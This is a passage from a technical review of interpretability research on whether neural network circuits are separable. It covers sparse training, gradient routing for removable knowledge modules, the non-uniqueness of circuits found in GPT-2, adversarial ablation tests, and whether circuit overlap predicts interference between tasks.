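Training with the clusterability loss also made the image classifier's circuits smaller. The team used ACDC to find a circuit for each class and counted its parameters. Without the loss, circuits had 61% more parameters on average. The loss penalises only the 1,024 connections between groups, about 0.4% of the network's 271,424 parameters. Deleting those connections can't explain the difference, so the rest of the network must have reorganised.

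However, the groups did not take on separate tasks. In the image classifier, one group was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary classifier also specialised in classes. In Gemma, the groups hardly specialised with or without the new loss. In GPT-2, the model with separate groups failed on about 80% of the samples when only one group in a layer was left running, no matter which group that was. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the groups did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

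One possible reason is that the loss depends on where the weights are but not on what they do, so a network can satisfy it by giving each group a quarter of every task. The researchers suspect that their groups are at the wrong level of detail and suggest looking for subtasks automatically.

Another way to encourage independence is to make modules work alone during training. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) uses only the most active module in a layer for each input and sets the others' outputs to zero, so the classification loss updates only the selected module. According to the paper, modules that all stay on during training may come to respond to different classes without being able to work independently. Responding to different classes is weak evidence of separation, since the ordinary version of Golechha's image classifier showed the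 same pattern.

### Removing nearly all the weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, limit the number of connections without defining any groups, and training determines which connections remain. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tighten the limit gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A weight that was set to zero can return because the training algorithm still computes its gradient.

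With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. Spreading one concept across many neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. The researchers can also widen the model without adding nonzero weights, which gives computations more room to separate. They also limit activity so that only about one signal in four is nonzero.

The models learned from Python code. To compare them, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. In a third, it must choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable, depending on whether the code defined the variable as a set or a string. Others involve telling "for" loops from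 "while" loops, swapping two variables and indenting the next line.

For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. The search learns masks, as Edge Pruning does, but for nodes instead of edges:

1. Give every node a mask parameter between −1 and 1. Keep the node if the parameter is above zero. Otherwise, apply mean ablation, with averages taken over the training data.
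2. Adjust the mask parameters to minimise the task loss plus a small penalty for each node kept. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no useful slope, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
3. Search for the number of nodes that just meets the target loss, then rescale the circuit's outputs to correct its confidence.
4. Repeat with different settings, 256 times for each model and task, and keep the best circuit.

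A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights between its remaining nodes. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model.

Part of this difference may come from the way the team counted edges. They included every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes, however little it contributed. Nearly all weights in a dense model are nonzero, so a dense circuit would have more edges than a sparse one even if both had the same nodes. The team says that removing edges directly would be better. In a later replication, another researcher counted nodes instead. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

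The circuit for closing strings, the simplest of the three the team studied by hand, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

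For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, which fits the compression view. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because of the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything else, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks.

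Gao and colleagues therefore think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes both problems as current.

A sparse model might still help to explain a dense one. The team trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's signals into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These results suggest that both models represent the type of quotation mark, but not that the dense model handles it in a separate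 circuit.

### What circuit size shows about separation

OpenAI calls the quotation-mark circuit disentangled, but the main measure in this work is circuit size, which doesn't determine how much circuits overlap. Two tasks could each have a circuit of nine edges and use the same nine, for an IoU of 1, while two circuits of 1,000 edges might share none.

Small circuits share few edges by chance, which limits one source of entanglement. But tasks in the same programming language have similar requirements, and a model with few connections might be more likely to reuse them across tasks. If so, sparse training could make circuits smaller while increasing their overlap.

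The team also showed that removing a circuit from the full model severely damages performance on the task that circuit performs. To show separation, they would also need to measure the effect on the other 19 tasks, which would give a specificity gap. They could also compute the overlap between all 190 pairs of circuits. Two versions of the set-or-string task differ only in whether the variable's name changes, so their circuits should overlap heavily. The circuits for quotation marks and nested lists should not overlap heavily unless the model reuses a general mechanism. OpenAI has released the models and circuits, so other researchers could make these comparisons.

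The paper comes closest to measuring separation when it counts the edges that connect a circuit's parts to the whole model. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other computations or do very little. Even if all 41 mattered, a person could trace them by hand, whereas a single neuron in a dense model has thousands.

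The other two circuits are much less isolated. A simplified version of the nested-list circuit has 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The simplification also leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. The seven channels that track a variable's type have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace either circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also report that many concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

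### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

These comparisons assume that the search finds circuits the model uses. In February 2026, the researcher who ran the replication reported that the search often fails to do this. The replication used sparse models trained on simple stories, and its tasks were choosing a pronoun for a named character, working out which of two characters a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

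The researcher first invented a nonsense task. After a clause about a male character, the model had to continue with the word "is", and after one about a female character, with "when". There is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain a circuit for this, but the search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the search finds real behaviour more easily. But finding a circuit of 30 nodes with a low loss is not enough to show that the model performs the task.

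Pruned circuits for real tasks also had problems, such as leaving out a step that the full model uses. When the full model chooses a pronoun, one attention head focuses on the character's name. The pruned circuit left out the nodes that direct this head's attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still chose the right pronoun because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

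Some nodes even changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements only in the circuit. An overlap score would count such a node as part of the task's mechanism, although it does that job only after the rest of the network has been removed.

The most practical test used new prompts. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name. A circuit could solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun on 89% of different-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first method. Of 100 searches from different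 starting points, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found a circuit that failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

Normalisation may explain part of this. Removing nodes weakens the signals, and normalisation then amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes that contribute only slightly to the right answer can seem to produce it alone. When the researcher held the amplification at its original level, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the amplification doesn't fully solve the problem.

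The researcher concludes that the pruning used to find circuits is flawed, but considers the results weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The replication also replaced removed signals with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even though they required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

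Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the removed nodes take values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. Their circuit for nested lists has better support, because they used it to predict mistakes in the full model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would have the opposite effect.

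Researchers can also study sparse models without pruning them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a test of single weights in the MLP blocks. The test sets a weight to zero, finds the places in ordinary text where the predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule can apply to at most half of the text, and it has to work on new text.

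About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. These results are better evidence of separation than circuit size, because a weight with many unrelated uses would be hard to describe in one short rule. Still, most of the sparse models' nonzero weights failed. A weight can also fail because its effect is too small to measure, and few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, so the comparison may understate how orderly the dense models are.

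### Assigning knowledge to chosen weights

None of these methods determines which computation ends up where. Gradient routing does. During training, a network runs forwards to make a prediction and then backwards to work out how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward run as it is and block part of the backward run, depending on the data. For a signal a, they use

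output = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output is always a. If m is 1, the weights behind the signal learn from this example, and if m is 0, they don't learn from it through this signal.

In one experiment, a network had to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. During training, the digits 0 to 4 could change only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, and a penalty kept the numbers small. A new decoder trained on the last 16 numbers alone could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a demanding test because a network trained on only half the digits normally encodes the other half well too.

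The labels don't have to be complete. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the places where the next word was "California" to a single channel of the residual stream. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that channel. The team calls this absorption. It probably happens because, once a region of the network contains a useful feature, training on related examples uses and strengthens that feature instead of building a new one elsewhere.

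Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the idea into a method for removing dangerous knowledge, called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons for the knowledge they may want to remove, and then treat the training data in three ways:

| Data | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly about the chosen topic | Learn | Take part, but don't learn |
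| Clearly about something else | Set to zero | Learn |
| Uncertain | Learn | Learn |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this on biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering biology articles out of the training data. The likely reason is that the filter misses some biology, which spreads through an ordinary network, whereas much of it collects in the reserved weights of a routed network.

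The removal was also hard to reverse. Retraining on biology took 92 million tokens to restore the original performance, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. A model trained without articles on biology or related fields also needed 92 million. Training the network to keep biology separate took about 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, less Spanish leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

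*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that gives each of several topics its own removable module, placed beside the main MLP in every layer. During training, a text on virology activates both the main network and the small virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the main network only with a fixed probability. Raising this probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more of that knowledge in the model when the module is removed, so designers can choose how much competence to give up for separation.

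Each score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. On children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general topics. Without its module for stories about deadlines, it scored 0.61 on those stories. A model that had never seen them scored 0.65, so removing the module worked about as well as leaving the stories out of training. Most of the remaining performance presumably came from general skill at writing stories, which the main network needs for every topic.

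In a model with 800 million parameters, modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp matched separate models trained on filtered data. Switching on several modules at once did no harm. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are far larger than the models in which sparse training has kept circuits simple.

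These experiments remove one module and measure the effect on both its own topic and the others, a test that is missing from the work on sparse models. But the topics still share the attention layers and the main MLPs, so their circuits could have a high edge overlap even though each module can be removed cleanly. Roland and colleagues also have to choose the topics in advance, and the method does not make the computations inside a module easier to read.

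## The view that there is no single circuit to separate

Any measurement of the overlap between two tasks rests on the assumption that each task has only one circuit. If task A has two circuits that work equally well, and only one of them shares edges with task B's circuit, the measured overlap depends on which of A's circuits the search finds.

This could already happen in the toy network used to explain the measures. Two halves of the data gave different circuits for task A, and only one of those circuits shared an edge with task B's circuit. More data would correct the difference if it is a sampling error. But if both circuits do task A equally well, no amount of data would give a reason to choose one over the other, and tasks A and B have no definite overlap.

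Chen and colleagues call the usual assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis and argue against it. Researchers rarely state it, but they rely on it when they compare search methods. Some benchmarks score a search by how well it recovers a known circuit, and others reward the smallest circuit that does the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that the standard procedure can't reveal a second circuit, because it averages the edge scores over all examples of a task and returns one circuit, even if the model handles some examples differently.

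### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The team ran each subgraph with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that gave the correct output for every input.

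They then tried to explain each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.6 when one is on and 1.2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if activity above 0.3 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.9. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways.

The team also worked in the other direction, by writing down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and then looking for neurons that behaved like those gates when the team changed their activity. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

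The number of circuits doesn't show how much they overlap. This network has 18 edges, so any two circuits with more than nine edges each must share some. Two circuits also counted as different even if they differed by a single edge. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This fits the compression view, since a network with more to compute has less room for alternatives.

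*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also reports that networks with wider hidden layers have more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to whether a circuit was unique. Sparse training may therefore make circuits smaller but still leave some tasks with more than one.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to all of the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many.

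They consider accepting several explanations as long as each predicts and controls the network's behaviour, much as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions. This works for someone who wants to use a circuit, but it doesn't help with measuring overlap, because two circuits can predict a model's behaviour equally well and share very different numbers of edges with a third.

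### Two nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for such alternatives in language models and tried to make them as different as possible. They started from DiscoGP, a search method that gives every edge a learnable score l and turns it into a probability σ(l) of keeping the edge. DiscoGP sets all other edges to zero, so the circuit has to do the task with no signal from the rest of the model. The team calls a circuit that can do this a sheaf. Once a search has found a circuit R, the next search minimises

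loss = fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ꜀ · completeness + λₒ · overlap

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l), summed over the edges in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph. The fidelity term rises when the circuit does the task badly, the sparsity term rises when it keeps many edges, and the completeness term rises when the rest of the model can still do the task. Keeping a new edge adds a penalty of λₛ/|E|, and keeping one that R already contains adds (λₛ + λₒ)/|E|. The search therefore reuses an edge only if doing so lowers the other terms enough to offset the larger penalty.

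The main test was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the gift task in which the model chooses between two names. The team found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each scored 100% on its own, and removing either from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The circuits shared 96 edges, for an IoU of 4.1%.

The team describes this as close to chance. With 32,491 candidate edges, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges and have an IoU of 1.9%, so the observed overlap is about double. The standard deviation for random sets is only 6 or 7 edges, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. However, circuits tend to concentrate in certain parts of a network. Two random sets drawn from the same 15,500 edges, slightly less than half the graph, would share about 96. The team's description is therefore reasonable if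 both circuits are concentrated in the same half of the network.

The penalty causes much of the difference between the circuits. When the team left it out and changed only the random seed, two circuits shared 292 edges, about 11 times as many as expected by chance, with an IoU of 18.5%. In a separate series of 20 searches with the penalty, the first two circuits shared 213 edges (13%). The 4.1% overlap shows how different two working circuits can be, but circuits from two ordinary searches would usually overlap more. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical, pairs of circuits found with the penalty had IoUs of 5% to 11%, and the circuits were at least 91% accurate.

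Circuits A and B overlap much more when measured by nodes, with an IoU of 64.2%. Most of this overlap is due to their size. They contain 68% and 73% of the nodes, and two random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 54%.

Node overlap still matters here because different edges at the same component can rely on the same weights. Circuits A and B connect the components differently but use many of the same weights.

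### What the circuits have in common

In the series of 20 searches, the circuits had 929 edges on average and an accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

The number of edges common to all 20 circuits is a strict measure of overlap, because an edge that appears in 90% of circuits has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Twenty random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did.

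The 11 common edges alone reach an accuracy of more than 90%. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit add less than ten points, but they almost entirely determine the IoU. Two circuits could therefore share the edges that matter most for the task and still have a very low IoU.

The team extracted a three-edge circuit from these 11 edges, and it was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the MLP block in layer 0, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

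A shortcut may explain how such a small circuit can do the task. The circuit has no edges to the head's query or key, so the head can't select particular words and probably attends to all of them equally. Researchers first mapped the circuit for this task in 2022 and found that this head lowers the probability of names it attends to. If the prompt mentions Jason and Dustin and then says that Dustin gave something away, Dustin appears twice and Jason once. The head would lower Dustin's probability more, leaving Jason as the answer. The full model is thought to detect the repeated name instead of counting names.

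The team argues that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. This is odd for edges on a single path, where removing one edge should do as much harm as removing two.

When the team prohibited all three edges, the search no longer found a circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. The answer is always the first name mentioned in one half of the prompts and always the second in the other, so a circuit for either half can pick a name by its position without detecting which name is repeated. These circuits are weak evidence that the original task can be done without the three edges.

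### Choices that change the circuit

The team also tested three other search methods without a penalty on overlap. ACDC has to test the heads within a layer in some order, although their numbering has no meaning. With interchange ablation, changing only that order gave circuits that averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared every time. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and had only 302 in common. EAP is deterministic, but its circuits changed when the team replaced the names in the prompts. Larger circuits changed more, although EAP's circuits did the task relatively poorly.

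The results for Edge Pruning are the most informative. In its usual form, this method requires a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Under this requirement, the least similar pair of circuits for the gift task had an IoU of 34%. When the team required only the right answer, the lowest IoU fell to 6%, while accuracy rose from 97% to 99%. For completing Python documentation, the lowest IoU also fell, from 34% to 11%.

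Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the full distribution only makes the search look stable. But the same result could mean that some circuits meet a weak requirement but would fail a stricter one.

### The subset-sum argument

The team also gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They treat the model as approximately linear, so each edge adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, and a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Suppose a circuit has to give the right name a lead of 5, and six edges contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. These edges can be split into three pairs that each add up to 5 (4 + 1, 3 + 2 and 3 + 2), which gives three circuits with no edges in common.

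With many prompts, each edge contributes a list of D numbers, one for each answer score on each prompt. To count the possible results, divide the range of each number into steps of width δ. If no contribution is larger than B, the sums for circuits of s edges fall into at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must land in the same box, and their scores then differ by at most δ. If there are enough circuits per box, two in the same box must also have a low IoU. Small differences in the scores don't matter as long as the right answer has a large enough lead.

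The condition on the number of circuits is hard to meet. The proof simplifies the graph to one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. But 1,000 prompts give at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10³⁰¹. The full graph has far more circuits, and prompts for the same task are so similar that many boxes would stay empty. Both facts help the argument, but neither proves that the condition holds.

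Another gap is that the proof assumes the circuits it considers have scores close to the full model's. It needs this assumption because two circuits in the same box agree with each other but could both be wrong. The linear approximation is also most reliable for small changes, whereas circuits A and B each leave out about 96% of the edges. The argument makes it plausible that GPT-2 has many circuits for a task, but the experiments are stronger evidence.

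### Redundant paths and logic gates

A more concrete explanation is that networks contain backup paths. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts edges by how they combine at the component that receives them. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately.

In their toy model, two inputs meet at an AND gate, two more meet at an OR gate, and an ADDER combines the results. The graph has six edges, but a circuit can leave out either input to the OR gate and still do the task. There are therefore two smallest faithful circuits with five edges each. They share four of the six edges, so their IoU is 4/6. Ten separate OR gates with two inputs each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits. If an OR gate joins two complete paths, two valid circuits can have almost nothing in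 common.

Most searches begin with the clean prompt and corrupt one edge at a time, which is called noising. Denoising does the reverse, starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring one edge at a time. Each method misses one kind of gate:

| Gate | Noising: corrupt one input | Denoising: restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The output is lost | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | The output returns |
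| ADDER | Part of the output is lost | Part of the output returns |

The order of the search can also matter. When ACDC corrupts the first input to an OR gate, the second still works, so ACDC removes the first. The gate then depends on the second, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested the second input first, it would have kept the first instead. EAP estimates the effect of each edge with all the others in place, so it tends to miss both inputs.

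Chen, Zhu and colleagues used both interventions together on GPT-2 small. In the gift task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. Many alternative circuits may therefore use interchangeable parts for the same step of one algorithm.

Using both interventions also made repeated searches agree more. With Edge Pruning, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits differed on about 90 fewer edges on average. This is a small change compared with the 2,255 edges on which circuits A and B differ. The two studies used different methods, but the comparison suggests that OR gates of this kind only partly explain why circuits are not unique.

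### Testing a circuit against an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues think the usual test is at fault. It removes everything outside a circuit at once, including parts that would have counteracted the circuit and other parts that would have suppressed those. A subgraph can then look sufficient because the parts that would have counteracted it are gone.

They compared three tests on circuits made of the weight parts that VPD finds. The ordinary test removes all parts outside the circuit, while the stochastic and adversarial tests weaken them in the two ways used in VPD's training. For the prompt about the princess and her crown, pruning with the ordinary test alone gave a circuit of six parts, while pruning with the stochastic and adversarial tests gave the 150-part circuit described earlier. The table shows the probability of "her", which is 0.586 in the full model.

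| Test | Six parts | 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Stochastic | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts also predict "her" when a lady loses her crown, so they are not meaningless. But they don't suppress the computations that would predict other words. The ordinary test switches those computations off, which is why the six parts seem to do better than the full model.

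The choice of test also changes the overlap between circuits. For the sentence about a prince, the ordinary test again gave six parts, but none were in the six-part circuit for the princess. The two small circuits therefore have an IoU of zero, compared with 0.44 for the larger ones.

The ordinary test can even miss parts that the model needs. In a second example, Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes an angle bracket after "u, v". Removing layer 1's attention outputs at the last position reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015 in the full model. In the circuit, the same removal reduced it to 0.021 under the adversarial test but left it at about 1.000 under the ordinary test.

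Adversarial tests also matter for combining circuits, because a circuit that works whatever the other parts are doing still works when another circuit runs beside it. Circuits that pass only the ordinary test may fail when combined, which could be why some of the string-editing circuits that Mondorf's team merged did worse together.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to affect most work that finds subnetworks with masks, which would include DiscoGP and Edge Pruning. But in their own test, even the circuit of 150 parts loses some performance to the adversary, and nobody knows how much robustness to require. They suggest that a circuit should at least withstand the ablations researchers expect to perform. They give only one adversarially pruned circuit for each prediction, so a very different set of parts might also have passed.

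### Whether the network or the test is responsible

A stricter test would not make every circuit unique. If two paths join at an OR gate, each passes even the adversarial test, because the output stays the same whatever happens to the other path. If they join at an ADDER gate, each path alone may give the right answer with the wrong probability, and so pass a test of accuracy but fail one that compares probabilities. The Edge Pruning results fit the second case, since circuits became more alike when they had to match the full model's probabilities.

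Removing circuit A from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the network outweighs B's effect on the output. Both possibilities count against the team's view that the alternative circuits independently support the task while the model runs normally.

A direct experiment would keep all of circuit B at full strength, remove the 1,062 edges that belong only to A, and let an adversary vary everything else, then repeat the test with the circuits reversed. If both circuits still reproduce the full model's probabilities, the network has two mechanisms. Researchers could also repeat the 20 searches with both the overlap penalty and adversarial ablation. Finding nearly disjoint circuits again would show that non-uniqueness is a property of the network. If the circuits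 became much more alike, or the search stopped finding alternatives, the weak test would be the more likely cause of the apparent non-uniqueness.

Such an experiment needs a check that the method can detect different mechanisms where they exist. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a sequence, but token frequency varied between sets of prompts.

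The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different edges. But edges found only with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team concludes that the searches found different versions of one mechanism.

As a check, they trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the search found different circuits that also worked differently. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ this much. The team didn't penalise overlap, though, so they may have missed nearly disjoint circuits like those in GPT-2.

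They also show that keeping too many edges can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. In these experiments, doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Since circuits A and B each contain about 70% of GPT-2's nodes, testing them this way would restore most of the network, and we would learn little about either circuit.

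Finally, researchers should test the alternative circuits on prompts that the search did not use, because a search can find an accurate circuit even for a nonsense task that the model never learned. For the gift task, a new sentence could mention Jason a second time before Dustin gives the necklace away. Each name would then appear twice, so counting names would no longer be enough to find the right answer. If circuits A and B still agreed with the full model on such prompts, including on its mistakes, they would be much less likely to be products of a weak test.

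## Does overlap predict interference between computations?

An overlap score compares two particular circuits, even if each task has several. It could still help someone who plans to remove or edit a circuit predict which other tasks will suffer, and comparing two lists of edges takes far less computing than removing every circuit in turn and testing every task. How well overlap predicts interference should depend on why computations share connections. If the sharing comes from reuse, damage to a common part should harm every task that needs it, so overlap should be a good guide. If it comes from compression, circuits can disturb each other without having an edge in common, so a low score is less reassuring.

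Researchers have used two tests: cross-task ablation, which measures interference directly, and cross-task faithfulness, which measures whether one task's circuit can replace another's. The tests can disagree. Suppose two tasks have circuits of 50 edges each and share one edge that both need. Removing either circuit breaks both tasks, even though neither circuit can perform the other's task and their IoU is only 1/99. Low cross-task faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that two tasks are independent.

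In 2024, Hanna's group introduced EAP-IG and warned against relying on overlap. They compared the circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG with those that earlier researchers had found by intervening on the model directly. Both methods' circuits had high node overlap with the earlier ones, but EAP's were less faithful than EAP-IG's. Overlap gives every part the same weight, so a circuit that lacks one essential edge out of a hundred still scores 0.99, although it may no longer do the task. The group recommended using faithfulness instead of overlap to compare the mechanisms behind different tasks.

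### Heads and MLP blocks compared with neurons

Li and Subramani measured both overlap and the effects of cross-task ablation. The revised version of their study covers five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, the gift task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard science questions from school exams. They compared nodes, not edges. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts from each task.

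They did this for heads and MLP blocks, and again for single MLP neurons, using two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total importance constant as it passes back from layer to layer.

In the table, necessity is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit than from removing a random set of nodes, as a share of normal accuracy. Recurrence is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

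| Nodes | Method | Overlap between tasks | Specificity gap | Necessity | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 on average | 0.7 points | 56% | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | Lower, but substantial | 5.4 points | 11% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | Near zero for most pairs | 29.4 points | About 51% | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | Near zero for most pairs | 26.8 points | About 51% | 4.5% |

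The gap is smallest where overlap is highest, as expected if overlap predicts interference. With EAP-IG's heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. With neurons, ablating the task's own circuit does far more harm. Using average values instead of zeros for the ablation makes little difference for heads and blocks, whose gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points.

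However, the rows differ in more than overlap. In the Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG's circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%). A tenth of such a model's 234 nodes is about 23, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 share at least 20, so their IoU can't fall below 0.77, whatever the tasks are. Zeroing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task. The high overlap and the tiny gap in these models therefore follow from the size of the units and reveal little about how the tasks are related.

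The gap also depends on how much a circuit matters, so a coarse circuit can be more specific than a small gap suggests. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks lower accuracy by only about 10 points more than random sets do, and their gap of 5.4 points is more than half of that difference. EAP-IG's circuits lower accuracy by nearly 50 points more than random sets do, and their gap of 0.7 points is less than 2% of that difference.

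A similar calculation shows that circuits with almost no overlap can still interfere. Removing a task's own neurons lowers its score by roughly 45 points more than removing random ones. It lowers the score by less than 30 points more than removing another task's neurons, so removing another task's neurons must do about 15 points more damage than removing random ones. Only the two sets of science questions have neuron circuits that clearly overlap, and that pair could account for at most about five of those 15 points. The rest comes from circuits that share hardly any neurons.

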